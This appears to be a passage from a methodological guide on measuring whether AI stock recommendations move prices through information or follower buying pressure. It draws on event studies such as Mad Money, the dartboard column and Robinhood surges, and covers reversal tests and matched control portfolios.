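The choice of model for normal returns rarely matters over a day or two. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) estimates how much a share rises when its company is named as a new member of the S&P 500. For the 1980s, five methods produced estimates between 3.05% and 3.27%. The market's average daily return is about 0.05%, so a moderate error in b usually changes the result little.

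The error can be serious when the market is volatile. In November 2008, news leaked that Timothy Geithner would become US Treasury Secretary, and one study found that financial firms connected to him gained a great deal. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu later pointed out that these firms had an average b of 1.43, against 0.83 for the comparison firms, and that the market moved by more than 6% on several of the days studied. On a day when the market rises 6%, the difference in b alone produces an apparent gain of 3.6 percentage points. The estimated benefit disappeared when they used a comparison portfolio that had moved like the connected firms before the news.

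Company news on the same day is a more common problem. Cervellati, Ferretti and Pattitoni, in *Market Reaction to Second-Hand News*, studied 154 "Stock of the Week" columns from the investment magazine of an Italian newspaper. The columns came out on Saturdays, and the shares had an average abnormal return of 0.9% the following Monday. But the shares had also gained on the Friday before publication. When the researchers dropped 34 columns that coincided with company announcements, press articles or new analysts' reports, the Friday gain disappeared and the Monday gain was almost unchanged at 0.88%.

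Dropping such cases would exclude many picks by an AI forecaster with search tools, since it will often be reacting to that morning's news. The remaining picks might be few and atypical. If the evaluator has minute-by-minute prices, it may be better to keep the picks and check whether the price moved when the news came out or when the pick was published.

The formula for t also assumes that the picks are independent, which they are not if many of them share a date. If a system publishes 100 picks on a morning when technology companies happen to have a good day, many of the picks may rise together. If the abnormal returns of any two picks have a correlation of just 0.1, the standard error of the average is 0.66% instead of 0.20%, and the average gain of 0.5% is no longer significant. The 100 picks then contain about as much evidence as nine independent ones. MacKinlay's remedy is to treat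 the picks as one portfolio and measure how much its abnormal return normally varies. Liang and colleagues did this by calculating their standard error from the daily variation in the average across all 120 picks. Using several AI systems may not help much, because supposedly independent trading signals from language models can share a bias, as *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) describes.

Shares in small companies may go hours or days without a trade. If the market rises on Monday afternoon but the share doesn't trade again until Tuesday, Monday's recorded return is too low and Tuesday's is too high. The market model then underestimates b. A common correction is to add the market's returns on the previous day and the next day to the regression and sum the three slopes.

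Individual trades can also look like price jumps. If sellers offer to sell a share at $10.10 and buyers bid $9.90, a purchase at $10.10 right after a sale at $9.90 shows up as a 2% gain, although neither quote has changed. The evaluator can avoid this by using the midpoint between the two quotes. Both corrections matter for AI picks because followers can move the share prices of small companies the most.

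Finally, prices may start rising before publication. In MacKinlay's data, the companies with good earnings had gained an abnormal 1.0% over the 20 trading days before the announcement, about half of their total gain by the end of day 0. Some investors had presumably anticipated the news. Measuring only day 0 leaves out that part of the effect, but including the earlier days may attribute gains to the announcement that it did not cause.

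People also like to recommend shares that have done well recently, and this inflates *a*. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu found that companies about to join the S&P 500 had been returning 0.13% a day, compared with 0.03% for the index. If *a* includes an extra 0.1% a day that does not continue after publication, the model subtracts 0.1 points too much from every later day. That hardly affects a one-day jump of 3%, but it takes 2.5 points off the CAR over 25 days, so the price seems to fall back when it has not. *Market response to analyst recommendations in the “dartboard” column* (Albert and Smaby, 1996) instead estimated normal returns from a period after publication. It found a similar jump on publication day but no significant fall afterwards.

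### Jumps without new information

The most thoroughly studied example of a published tip is "Heard on the Street", a daily *Wall Street Journal* column that reported what stock analysts were saying about companies. Lloyd-Davies and Canes (1978), in *Stock Prices and the Publication of Second-Hand Information*, studied such recommendations because analysts had already given them to their clients. If those clients had traded on everything worth knowing, publication should have had no effect. The study found that publication did affect prices. *Stock Price Reactions to The Wall Street Journal's Securities Recommendations* (Liu, Smith and Syed, 1990) and *Stock Prices and the Dissemination of Analysts' Recommendations* (Beneish, 1991) found the same. The table gives the average abnormal returns on publication day, as compiled by Cervellati and colleagues.

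| Study | Years covered | Buy recommendations | Day 0, buys | Sell recommendations | Day 0, sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd-Davies and Canes | 1970–71 | 597 | +0.92% | 188 | −2.37% |
| Beneish | 1978–79 | 286 | +1.01% | 118 | −1.00% |
| Liu and colleagues | 1982–85 | 566 | +1.54% | 286 | −1.99% |

The researchers mostly favoured information as the explanation for the jump. Lloyd-Davies and Canes found that prices did not return to their earlier level within 20 trading days, and concluded that the analysts' clients had not fully moved the price when they first heard the advice. Beneish questioned whether the column was second-hand. Analysts have reasons to talk to a newspaper before they tell their clients, and a reporter who works out a consensus from several analysts may have produced new information. The jump remained after Beneish removed companies with other news and those whose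 analysts had issued reports just before publication.

Some of the column's effect also came before publication. Liu and colleagues found smaller but significant price movements, with heavier trading, on the two preceding days. During part of the period they studied, in 1983 and early 1984, R. Foster Winans, one of the column's writers, was leaking its contents to stockbrokers in advance. Cervellati and colleagues list a follow-up study by Liu's team in which the jump for buy recommendations fell from 1.87% in 1982–84 to 1.09% in 1984–85, after the scandal. Readers may have trusted the column less, or it may have contained less useful information, and the two figures fit either explanation.

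EntreMed, a small American biotechnology company whose drugs had shrunk tumours in mice, is a clearer case. *Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer* (Huberman and Regev, 2001) describes how its shares rose after the *New York Times* ran an article about the drugs on a Sunday in May 1998. The shares had closed at about $12.06 on the Friday. On the Monday they opened at $85 and closed near $52, up about 330% from Friday's close. Yet the journal *Nature* had published the findings more than five months earlier, and popular newspapers, including the *Times*, had covered them then.

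Investors had also reacted the first time, when the *Nature* article came out. According to the Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*, the shares rose 28% to $15.25, which implies an earlier price of about $11.90. By the Friday before the Sunday article, the shares had lost nearly all of that gain. EntreMed's chief financial officer attributed the second jump to wider awareness, not to new findings. It is hard to believe that the Sunday article made the company worth more than four times as much, even if its prominence was itself information because it suggested that a serious newspaper thought highly of the research.

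The price fell from its peak but closed above $30 throughout the next three weeks, and Huberman and Regev call the rise permanent. So a gain can last even without new facts about the company. They also found that other biotechnology shares rose along with EntreMed's. An evaluator who used those shares as the benchmark for EntreMed would have underestimated the article's effect.

AI systems could easily produce smaller versions of this episode. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity with three styles of prompt and found that their stock recommendations sometimes relied on outdated or invented information. If a chatbot gives thousands of people a trial result as a reason to buy a stock, the price may jump even if the result is five months old or made up.

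### Dating an AI recommendation

An evaluator has to construct a day 0 for a chatbot's recommendation because, unlike a newspaper column, it doesn't reach all its readers on the same morning. The chatbot advises users in private, one at a time, and may recommend the same share thousands of times over several months. Its answer depends on how the user words the question, can differ when the same user asks twice, and may change when the developer releases a new version.

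The price effect of a pick is much harder to detect when the same advice goes out gradually. Suppose a pick raises the price by 3% in total, and the share's unexplained return has a standard deviation of 2% a day. If all the followers buy on the same morning, an evaluator needs only about four picks for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. If they buy evenly over 20 trading days, the evaluator needs about 70 picks, even with an event window that covers exactly those days. A one-day window would capture only 0.15 percentage points of the rise, so the evaluator would need about 1,400 picks.

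Publication is easiest to date when an operator posts picks publicly. Day 0 is then the day of the first posting, when followers could first read the pick, even if the system produced it earlier. Engelberg, Sasseville and Williams (2009), in *Market Madness?*, found that shares recommended on the television programme *Mad Money* moved during the hour the programme aired, but not while the presenter was taping it. They also counted only first-time recommendations, which is a sensible rule for an AI system that repeats its picks. For copy-trading services, where followers' orders may arrive within minutes, the evaluator should compare prices just before and just after the posting, because little other news will arrive in such a short time.

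The release day of a new chatbot version can also serve as day 0. The evaluator can ask the old and new versions the same questions and list the shares that only the new one recommends. A developer is unlikely to time a release around a small company's share price, so the timing is close to random for most of the shares. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu found that short event windows are reliable under roughly those conditions.

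However, all the shares then have the same event date, so the evaluator has to allow for their tendency to move together. Developers may also introduce a version gradually, which blurs the date. A new version may also have been trained on more recent data. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) lists knowledge cutoffs (the dates when models' training data end) of June 2024 for GPT-4.1 and January 2025 for two versions of Gemini 2.5. A model with seven more months of company news may favour shares that did well in those months, which would again inflate a.

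Evaluators should record the model version behind every forecast. *When Is Fresh AI Stock Analysis Worth It?* (Ramdowar, 2026) evaluates a stock-forecasting platform whose archive contains forecasts from two Gemini models. In such an archive, a change in a company's forecast could come from news about the company or from the switch of model.

When a system neither posts its picks nor announces its changes, the evaluator can sample it repeatedly. For example, the evaluator could ask a chatbot for five promising small companies 200 times a day, using a fixed mixture of wordings taken from real users' questions. Suppose one share appears in about 10% of the answers for weeks, and then in 45%. Chance variation in these percentages has a standard deviation of only two to four points, so the advice has clearly changed. The evaluator might define day 0 as the first day on which a share appears in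 at least 30% of answers after a month below 15%.

The evaluator must fix the rule for choosing the date before looking at any prices. Otherwise they may be tempted to pick the date with the largest jump. If daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2%, the largest over 20 days will average about 3.7%, even if nobody has recommended the share.

Sampling shows what the chatbot tends to recommend, but not how many people asked or what they did next. An article from Singapore Management University notes a similar limitation in a study of ChatGPT and share prices, whose data do not show whether investors wanted recommendations or only help reading documents. The operator's logs could show when advice about a share began to reach large numbers of users.

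Logs would introduce their own bias, because people tend to ask about shares that are already in the news. Hirshleifer and co-authors found that the use of AI on WallStreetBets, an online forum for amateur investors, tends to rise after surges of buying by small investors. Asking the chatbot the same questions every day avoids this bias, but its answers can still be biased. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024) found that both ChatGPT and Claude expected recent returns to continue. Better prompts reduced this tendency only modestly, according to Princeton's (2026) summary of a talk by the finance researcher Clifton Green. An AI system's picks are therefore likely to have been rising before day 0, so the evaluator should report the returns from before that day alongside the jump.

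### Information and price pressure

Even when the timing of a jump is well established and there is no other news around it, the jump may reflect information, *price pressure* (a price change that followers cause simply by buying or selling), or both. Heavy trading does not show which, because people trade on good information as well as on bad advice.

Comparing buy and sell recommendations can help show whether a column moves prices by attracting attention or by conveying information. Cervellati and colleagues point out that small investors can buy any of thousands of shares but usually sell only the ones they own. If a column merely attracts attention, its buy recommendations should move prices more than its sell recommendations. In the Italian magazine, which printed only facts that were already public, shares with favourable ratings rose by 1.16% on day 0, while those with neutral or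 unfavourable ratings showed no significant change. In "Heard on the Street", sell recommendations moved prices at least about as much as buy recommendations did, which fits better with the column conveying information.

This comparison would be much less useful for the copy-trading portfolios that follow AI picks. Copiers already own the portfolio's stocks, so when it sells one, their accounts sell it too. Copying would then push prices down on sales as much as it pushes them up on purchases, so symmetrical jumps would not be evidence that the picks contained information.

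The size of the jump does not show how much each cause contributed. An abnormal return of 3.33% could come entirely from followers' buying, entirely from accurate information that would have reached the market a month later anyway, or from both.

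## Testing whether the jump reverses

If a price jumps because a pick contained accurate information, it should stay up, since the company is worth more than investors had thought. A jump caused by followers rushing to buy should fade after they stop, since nothing about the company has changed. Researchers treat a later fall towards the old price, known as a *reversal*, as evidence of price pressure.

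In the earlier example, followers pushed a $10 share to $10.80. If this was only price pressure, the price should drift back to about $10 in the absence of news. If the system had instead foreseen good sales figures, the price would stay at $10.80, which it would have reached without the pick once the company reported. In both cases the announcement effect, which is the gap between the actual price and the price without the pick, shrinks to zero. An evaluator sees only the actual price, but can use whether it falls to help tell the two cases apart.

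### Measuring a reversal

Let CAR(j) be the average cumulative abnormal return when the jump is over, usually at the end of day 1, and CAR(k) the same figure on a later day k. Then

share of the jump lost by day k = 1 − CAR(k) / CAR(j)

If the average pick is up 3.2% after day 1 and 0.8% after day 25, it has lost 75% of the jump. A negative percentage means the price kept rising. The evaluator should divide the average loss since day 1 by the average jump rather than average the picks' individual ratios, because a pick that barely moved at first can have a ratio in the thousands of per cent.

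Adding up daily returns makes reversals look smaller than they are. A share that rises from $10 to $12 gains 20%, then loses 16.7% when it falls back to $10. These returns add up to a 3.3% gain, although the price is back where it started. *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (Barber, Huang and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by compounding each share's daily returns and subtracting the market's compounded return over the same days.

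A second version of the test checks whether anyone could have profited from the pick by buying after the jump. The evaluator simulates buying each share at the close of day 1 and measures the abnormal return from then on. A loss suggests price pressure, while a gain suggests that the pick contained information the market was slow to absorb. A result near zero is harder to interpret, because we would expect it from a skilled forecaster whose followers immediately moved the price to the right level. A system can therefore fail this tradable test and still know a great deal about companies.

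### Share tips in print and on television

*The “Dartboard” Column* (Barber and Loeffler, 1993) applied the first version to the professionals' picks in "Investment Dartboard". The shares had an average abnormal return of about 4% over the two days after publication, and trading volume doubled. Part of the gain disappeared within 25 trading days. Barber and Loeffler concluded that naive buying and real information had both contributed to the initial gain.

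Liang (1999), in *Price Pressure*, studied the same column and found that the two-day jump reversed within fifteen days, and that investors who followed the professionals made a risk-adjusted loss of 3.8% over six months. Liang attributed the jump mainly to naive investors. Albert and Smaby found no significant fall. Studies of this one column have therefore found a partial reversal, a full reversal and no reversal, which is uncomfortable even though they did not all cover the same picks.

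A 2009 working paper on *Mad Money* by Engelberg and colleagues is more detailed. Jim Cramer, a former hedge fund manager, presented the programme every weekday on the American business channel CNBC. The researchers collected 391 shares that Cramer first recommended buying between November 2005 and June 2006. The programme went out at 6 p.m., after the stock market closed, so they measured the return from that day's closing price to the next morning's opening price. They then subtracted the average return on companies of similar size and with a similar ratio of accounting value to market value.

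For the 331 picks with complete data, the average overnight abnormal return was 3.38%. It was 6.69% for the smallest companies and 0.67% for the largest. Because the rise came during the hour of the broadcast, news from earlier in the day is unlikely to have caused it.

Engelberg and colleagues also had audience figures from Nielsen, the television ratings company. Across 123 episodes, the 6 p.m. showing drew between 73,000 and 304,000 viewers. The overnight jump was larger when more households earning over $60,000 a year were watching. About 34,000 more of these households than usual (one standard deviation) added over 0.8 percentage points to the jump. The number of poorer households watching made no detectable difference, presumably because few of them bought shares.

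These figures suggest buying pressure, since Cramer's picks were unlikely to be better on evenings when more wealthy people were watching. Each additional pick that Cramer discussed on the same evening also lowered the jump by about 0.4 to 0.5 points, as if viewers were dividing their money. Shares that callers asked about in a quick-fire segment rose 2.5 to 2.9 points less than those Cramer had chosen and explained. This also fits buying pressure, but it could also mean that Cramer knew less about those companies.

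The average cumulative abnormal return peaked at just over 3% two days after the broadcast and had fallen below 2% by day 19. When the company had no other news from the day before the broadcast to the day after, the average fell from 3.8% after one day to 1.1% after 50 days, reversing about 71% of the jump. When there was other news, it rose from 2.0% to 2.7%.

We would expect this contrast if news has a lasting effect on prices and a television tip mostly does not. In *Does Public Financial News Resolve Asymmetric Information?*, Tetlock (2009) also found that, for American companies between 1979 and 2007, ten-day reversals were 38% smaller after days with news than after days without it. But the companies with news in the *Mad Money* sample were also larger than those without. Once Engelberg and colleagues controlled for size, other news had no detectable effect on the overnight jump, so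 size may also explain part of the difference in reversals.

### Portfolios that buy after the jump

Two picks published a week apart share most of their 50-day windows, so they are not independent even though their dates differ. A *calendar-time portfolio* deals with this by turning all the picks into a single investment. Suppose a system publishes one pick every Monday. The evaluator buys it on Tuesday and sells it 50 trading days later, so the portfolio holds about ten shares at any time. The evaluator then fits

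Rp − Rf = α + b(Rm − Rf) + s·SMB + h·HML + m·MOM + e

Here Rp is the portfolio's return for the day or month, Rf is the return on a safe asset and Rm is again the market's return. The next three terms are the returns on small companies minus large ones, on cheap shares minus expensive ones, and on recent winners minus recent losers. α is the average return per period that these terms leave unexplained, called the abnormal return. Its standard error allows for shares that move together.

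Engelberg and colleagues built such portfolios by buying one trading day after each broadcast. The table gives their estimates of monthly α, with standard errors in brackets.

| Holding period | All picks | Picks with no other news |
|---|---|---|
| 50 trading days | −1.0% (0.7) | −1.1% (0.3) |
| 100 trading days | −0.9% (0.6) | −1.2% (0.5) |
| 250 trading days | −0.6% (0.4) | −0.3% (0.4) |

Viewers who bought the next day would have done worse than the benchmark in every case, though only the first two figures in the last column are statistically significant. The 50-day portfolios existed for just 11 months, which is very little data for estimating five coefficients. Engelberg and colleagues also tested buying before the broadcast. No viewer could have done this, but it gives Cramer credit for the jump. The estimates became positive but were not statistically significant. The evidence against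 Cramer's skill is therefore weaker than the evidence that prices fell back.

Barber and colleagues had far more data, with nearly 5,000 cases between 2018 and 2020 in which the number of users holding a share on the trading app Robinhood surged in one day. Over the next five days, the shares lost 3.5% relative to the market. The loss reached almost 5% after 20 days and changed little after that. A calendar-time portfolio that bought at the close on the day of the surge and held for five days lost between 0.55% and 0.61% a day.

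The losses were larger after a larger surge in holders. When the number of holders rose by at least 10%, the average loss over the following month was 1.8%. In the 45 cases where it rose by at least 750%, the loss was 19.6%. The shares rose 14% on average on the day of the surge, but the app's users were often chasing a price that had already moved, so they caused only an unknown part of that rise. These figures therefore can't show what fraction of their effect was later lost. The tradable test avoids this problem because it starts after the rise. The shares also lost 1.5% to 2.3% over five days when the surge followed an overnight fall in the price, so the losses are not just what happens after any sharp rise.

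### Prices that stay up without good reason

A price can stay up even when followers caused most of the jump. The most common reason is that real information sometimes takes weeks to reach the price. After a company reports surprisingly good earnings, for example, its shares tend to keep rising slowly, a pattern called *post-earnings-announcement drift*. Suppose a pick raises a price by 3.3%, of which 1.3 points are information and 2 points are price pressure. Over the next 50 days, the 2 points of price pressure fade, but the market absorbs another 2 points of good news about the company. The price stays level, so the share of the jump lost is zero, even though price pressure caused about 60% of the jump. The 3.3% gain on day 1 was mostly influence, but by day 50 it is a fair measure of what the forecaster knew.

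AI systems may change how long this drift lasts. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) had six leading language models predict share returns from news headlines, and found that drift after earnings reports was stronger for small companies when the models disagreed. Shares the models disagreed about also had lower returns later. If one system recommends a share and others rate it poorly, the price may fall afterwards even if nobody acted on the recommendation, and the evaluator could mistake the fall for a reversal.

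Reversals also depend on someone being willing to sell. An investor who thinks a share is too expensive but doesn't own it can borrow one, sell it and hope to buy it back for less, which is called *short selling*. On the day after Cramer's picks, short sales rose from 2.5 to 4.2 per thousand shares in existence. The cost of borrowing the shares also rose, mostly for those that had jumped the most. Short selling is riskier when a share's price swings widely for reasons unrelated to the wider market, and such shares had the largest jumps on *Mad Money*. So the overpriced shares had the prices that other investors found hardest to correct, and measuring over a short window would have made their gains look permanent.

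With AI portfolios, the buying may not stop. Investors were still adding money to the copied Claude portfolio months after it started, and each new copier buys the shares that the portfolio already holds. While money keeps coming in, price pressure can last and look like the market slowly absorbing information. An evaluator with access to the operator's records should check whether the later gains came on days of heavy inflows.

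The followers' next trade can also distort this test. *Destabilizing Financial Advice* (Da, Larrain and colleagues, 2018) studied a Chilean firm that told pension savers when to switch between share funds and bond funds. Its frequent recommendations produced large, coordinated flows of money and put significant pressure on share prices. When an adviser like this reverses a recommendation to buy shares, its followers sell together. The resulting fall in price is the announcement effect of the second recommendation, so the evaluator should end the first recommendation's window before the second is issued.

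### Prices that fall for other reasons

Many forecasters recommend shares that have just risen, and some of those shares would have fallen anyway. *Finfluencers* (Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues, 2024) analysed 72 million posts by more than 29,000 people on StockTwits, a social network for investors. It estimated that 55% of them gave advice that lost about 2.3% a month relative to the benchmark, and that these people had more followers than the skilled minority. Bursts of posts from the less skilled coincided with price peaks. A reversal after such a post is therefore only weak evidence that followers had pushed the price up, though it is good evidence that the advice was poor.

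Estimating normal returns from a period when a share was rising fast can also exaggerate a reversal. An early version of the *Mad Money* study did this and found that prices fell all the way back. About 41% of Cramer's picks were among the fifth of shares that had risen most over the previous year. When Engelberg and colleagues instead compared each pick with similar companies, they found only a partial reversal.

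The other problem is noise, which grows with the length of the window. The table shows roughly how many independent picks an evaluator needs for an 80% chance of detecting a reversal at the 5% significance level, if the jump was 3% and each share's unexplained return has a standard deviation of 2% a day.

| Trading days after the jump | Picks needed if the whole jump reverses | Picks needed if half of it reverses |
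|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | 70 |
| 20 | 70 | 279 |
| 50 | 174 | 698 |
| 250 | 872 | 3,488 |

For the 173 *Mad Money* picks with no other news, the same assumption about daily returns would give a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 126% for the share of the jump lost by day 50. That rules out no reversal, but it is consistent with anything from a small reversal to a complete one. With only 50 picks the interval would be even wider, so an evaluator who finds "no significant reversal" after 50 days has learned almost nothing and should report the interval instead.

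### When influence changes the company

In the cases so far, price pressure was temporary because the followers' trades left the company itself unchanged, but an announcement can also change the company. Suppose a company earns $8 million a year and owes $100 million at 6% interest, so it can comfortably pay the $6 million annual interest. A widely followed AI system then announces that the company will probably default. When the debt comes up for renewal, the lenders demand 9%, and the company defaults because it cannot pay $9 million a year. Its shares fall on the day of the announcement and never recover, so a reversal test would classify the forecast as information. The forecast also gets a good Brier score, although the company would have survived if the operator had withheld it.

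Credit rating agencies have faced this problem for decades. Manso (2013), in *Feedback effects of credit ratings*, modelled a company whose interest payments go up when its rating goes down. The owners keep paying until cash flow falls so low that they would rather give up the company. Higher interest makes them give up sooner, so a low rating raises the default risk it is meant to measure.

Several rating policies can then be accurate, just as a forecast can have several fixed points. Under a "soft" policy, ratings are high, interest rates are low and default is rare, while under a "tough" one, ratings are low, interest rates are high and default is common. An agency using either policy would have an excellent record. In one of Manso's numerical examples, the expected cost of bankruptcy was close to zero under the soft policy and about 10% of the value of the company's assets under the tough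 one.

Competition between rating agencies can make the problem worse. Many loan contracts set the interest rate by the lower of two ratings. In Manso's model, only the tough policy survives under such contracts, because a harsher agency changes the company's behaviour and so makes the gentler agency's ratings wrong. A league table of AI credit forecasters would have the same flaw if lenders followed the most pessimistic one. Manso suggests having the company pay the agency a fee for as long as the company survives. An agency that cares mainly about accuracy would then choose the soft policy from among the accurate ones. The fee must be small, or the agency will start to rate its customers too generously.

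The rating agencies found this circularity awkward. In a 2002 survey by Moody's, 87.5% of companies said they had contracts with terms that depended on their rating. A few months earlier, its rival Standard & Poor's had explained why it usually ignored such terms: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". Standard & Poor's later accepted that ratings could take these terms into account.

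To show that a rating has an effect of its own, researchers need cases where it changed for reasons unrelated to the company. Manso cites one from 2005, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers changed the rules for its bond indices. Some bonds moved from high yield to the safer investment grade, though the companies behind them had not changed, and their prices rose. *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* uses the fact that agencies seldom rate a company above its home country. When the country is downgraded, its strongest companies can be downgraded too, and they respond by cutting back.

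A rating can influence investment even if investors don't believe it. In *Credit Ratings and Investments*, Bayona, Peia and Vlahu (2023) ran experimental markets with and without a rating agency. Where ratings could affect the companies, ratings influenced investment mainly by changing what participants expected other investors to do, rather than what they thought of the companies. Similarly, a lender may consider an AI system's warning baseless and still refuse to renew a loan because other lenders might panic.

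For ordinary share tips, this lasting effect is probably small. Suppose the company in the $10.80 example has 10 million shares and sells another million while the price is inflated. It collects $10.8 million for shares worth $10 million. The extra $0.8 million, spread over 11 million shares, raises the value of each to about $10.07, so about 7 of the 80 cents are permanent. The effect would be far larger for a company that needed the cash to stay in business. A reversal test is therefore most misleading for companies that depend on outside money, which are often the small companies whose prices followers can move most easily.

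### How long to watch an AI recommendation

Most AI recommendations are poor candidates for a reversal test. In *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (2026), Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan found that daily share recommendations from several language models favoured large companies, recent winners and companies with heavy media coverage. The portfolios had no statistically significant abnormal returns. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots Chase Headlines When Picking Stocks, Research Finds* (2026), one version of ChatGPT kept 18% to 20% of its portfolio in the chipmaker Nvidia, and the companies it held appeared in nearly ten times as many news articles as the average company. Followers are unlikely to move Nvidia's price measurably, and with so much news there would be few quiet periods to test for a reversal. Barber and colleagues found no reversal among companies worth more than $1 billion.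 Evaluators should concentrate on small companies and report those results separately.

For a copy-trading service, five trading days is a sensible main horizon. Followers' orders arrive almost together and then stop, so most of the price pressure should fade quickly unless new copiers keep joining. Most of the losses in the Robinhood shares came within five days. MediaCat's *Influencers can move markets* describes a study of Instagram in which strongly worded posts by top influencers moved a company's shares by 0.5% the next day, but had no significant effect after four trading days. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) found that price movements linked to ChatGPT users' selling also reversed within days.

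A publicly posted pick of a small, rarely traded share needs a longer window, perhaps 20 trading days, because followers read it at different times and short selling is difficult. A 20-day window would have captured most of the fall after Robinhood surges and a good part of the fall after *Mad Money*. A second check at about 65 trading days would include the company's next quarterly report. If the system foresaw good results, the report should confirm them, and by then the price would have reached the same level even without the pick. Under the table's assumptions, this later check needs about 230 picks to detect even a complete reversal of a 3% jump.

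When a chatbot recommends a share privately over several weeks, the evaluator should start looking for a reversal only after the recommendations have become infrequent. Starting on the first day would mix new buying with the fading of old buying. If the chatbot keeps recommending the share often, the evaluator may have no period in which to look for a reversal and will need another method.

The evaluator should choose one main horizon for each type of recommendation before looking at prices. Testing at 5, 20 and 65 days and reporting whichever result is significant could raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% to as much as 14%. By contrast, an operator who wants to look skilled is tempted to choose a horizon so short that the price has not had time to fall.

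## Choosing control portfolios and placebo picks

An evaluator can estimate what a share would have done without the pick by watching similar shares over the same days. The usual event study estimates this with a formula, and a reversal test works only after followers have stopped buying. A *control portfolio* is a set of comparable shares that the system did not recommend. A *placebo pick* is a share that the evaluator draws at random, or one that the system chose but the operator never published. The evaluator tracks it in the same way as a real recommendation.

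### Matching on size, valuation and past returns

Shares of the same kind tend to rise and fall together, so a forecaster who favours a kind that is doing well will beat the market without knowing anything about the individual companies. Volatile shares are the simplest case. The slope b in the market model is usually called *beta*. If a system's picks have a beta of 1.6 and the market beats a savings account by 10% in a year, the picks should beat the account by about 16%. The six-point lead over the index looks like skill, but the picks should trail the index by about as much if the market falls short of the account by 10%.

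A forecaster can also look skilled just by picking famous shares. Most famous companies are large and have done well, so their shares perform well whenever large recent winners lead the market. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, suggests that language models favour such shares because large companies dominate the analyst reports and media coverage that the models learn from.

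*Measuring Mutual Fund Performance with Characteristic-Based Benchmarks* (Daniel, Grinblatt and colleagues, 1997) developed the standard remedy. It sorts shares into fifths by the company's market value, then by its ratio of accounting value to market value, and then by the share's return over the previous year. This produces 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 groups, and each share's benchmark is the return on its group. Suppose a pick gains 6% in a month when the index gains 1% and the pick's group gains 4.5%. The pick beats the index by 5 percentage points but beats similar shares by only 1.5.

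The researchers' public data set re-forms the groups once a year, on 30 June, according to Wermers's *Download Page for Daniel, Grinblatt, Titman, and Wermers (DGTW; 1997) Characteristic-Based Benchmarks* (2013). That is too slow for a system that tends to pick shares that have just risen. If a share had an average past return in June and then tripled by March, it would still be grouped with average performers. The evaluator should re-sort the shares every month, or find the closest matches on the day before publication. Measuring the traits after publication would be a mistake because the price jump from the announcement would count towards the share's size and past return.

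Matching matters more as the horizon gets longer. *Detecting long-run abnormal stock returns* (Barber and Lyon, 1997) found that tests using a market index as the benchmark over one to five years too often detect abnormal returns when there are none.

But matching can also hide real skill. Suppose a system correctly predicts that chipmakers will do well and recommends ten of them. If the controls are chipmakers too, the picks will do no better than the controls, and the system will appear to have no skill. Daniel and colleagues therefore measured *selectivity*, the ability to choose shares that beat others of their kind, separately from *timing*, the ability to move into a kind before it does well. They found some selectivity but no timing ability among more than 2,500 share funds between 1975 and 1994.

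An evaluator of an AI system should report both its gains from picking companies and its gains from timing industries. Followers can push up the price of one small company much more easily than the prices of a whole industry, so the gains from timing are less likely to come from the system's influence.

### Tracking AI portfolios

Carlin and colleagues used this kind of matching in their study of AI-managed portfolios. Starting in August 2025, they asked the models every day, before the later prices existed, for shares that would beat a market index over the following year. Over six months, the portfolios beat the S&P 500 by a statistically significant 1.748%, but their 0.644% lead over shares of similar size, valuation and past return was not statistically significant.

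When free to choose, the models picked shares with an average beta of 1.6. That beta alone would have put the picks 1.75% ahead of the index in any six months when the index beat safe assets by 2.9%. Matching on size, valuation and past returns does not equalise beta, so the remaining 0.644% may also include some reward for risk. Chipmakers made up 40.9% of the portfolios on average, and the lead over the index did not hold after a correction for industry. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion.

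Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk are more optimistic. They found that language models can outperform the market when people guide and supervise them, and that official company filings make the models' picks more accurate. But outperforming the market is an easier test than outperforming matched shares, and the supervisors would deserve part of the credit.

The controls should resemble what followers hold. *Unanimously Bullish* tracked daily calls on 24 large shares from February to November 2026. One policy it tracked bought on a combined signal from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek and sold on a Sell from DeepSeek. Scored call by call, the policy had a beta of only 0.69, because a Sell counts as a success when the market falls. A follower would only have sold shares they already held, and their invested money would have had a beta of 1.63. That money earned 51% a year more than its beta predicted, but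 the result was barely significant (t = 2.00). Most of the gain came from two chipmakers, Micron and AMD, and the policy's rules had been developed on the same data.

### The dartboard contest

The *Wall Street Journal*'s "Investment Dartboard" column, which started in October 1988, ran a long-running stock-picking contest with built-in placebo picks. Each month, four professionals chose a share each, while four amateurs threw darts at the newspaper's stock listings. The column published both sets of picks.

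Liang and colleagues compared their 120 professional picks with 120 of the dart picks, all from the column's first three years. The table shows average abnormal returns, added up from the day of publication.

| Trading days | Professionals | Darts | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | +2.87% | −0.34% | +3.21 |
| 0 to 5 | +2.35% | +0.25% | +2.10 |
| 0 to 21 | +0.89% | +0.76% | +0.13 |
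| 0 to 42 | −1.51% | +1.51% | −3.02 |
| 0 to 84 | −6.31% | −0.96% | −5.35 |
| 0 to 125 | −9.22% | +0.12% | −9.34 |

Being named in the column was not enough to raise a share's price. The 95% confidence interval for the dart picks' average return on day 0 was roughly −0.76% to +0.08%, so any boost from being named without an endorsement was tiny. Readers must have been responding to the professionals' reputations, their reasons, or both. The dart picks came with neither, so comparing them with the professionals' picks cannot separate the two effects.

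The difference after six months is less certain. It was barely significant in the researchers' own test (t = −1.97), and 6.3 points of it would disappear if the market model's *a* were too high by 0.05% a day for the professionals' shares. Comparing the raw returns of matched shares over the same days would avoid relying on an estimate of *a*.

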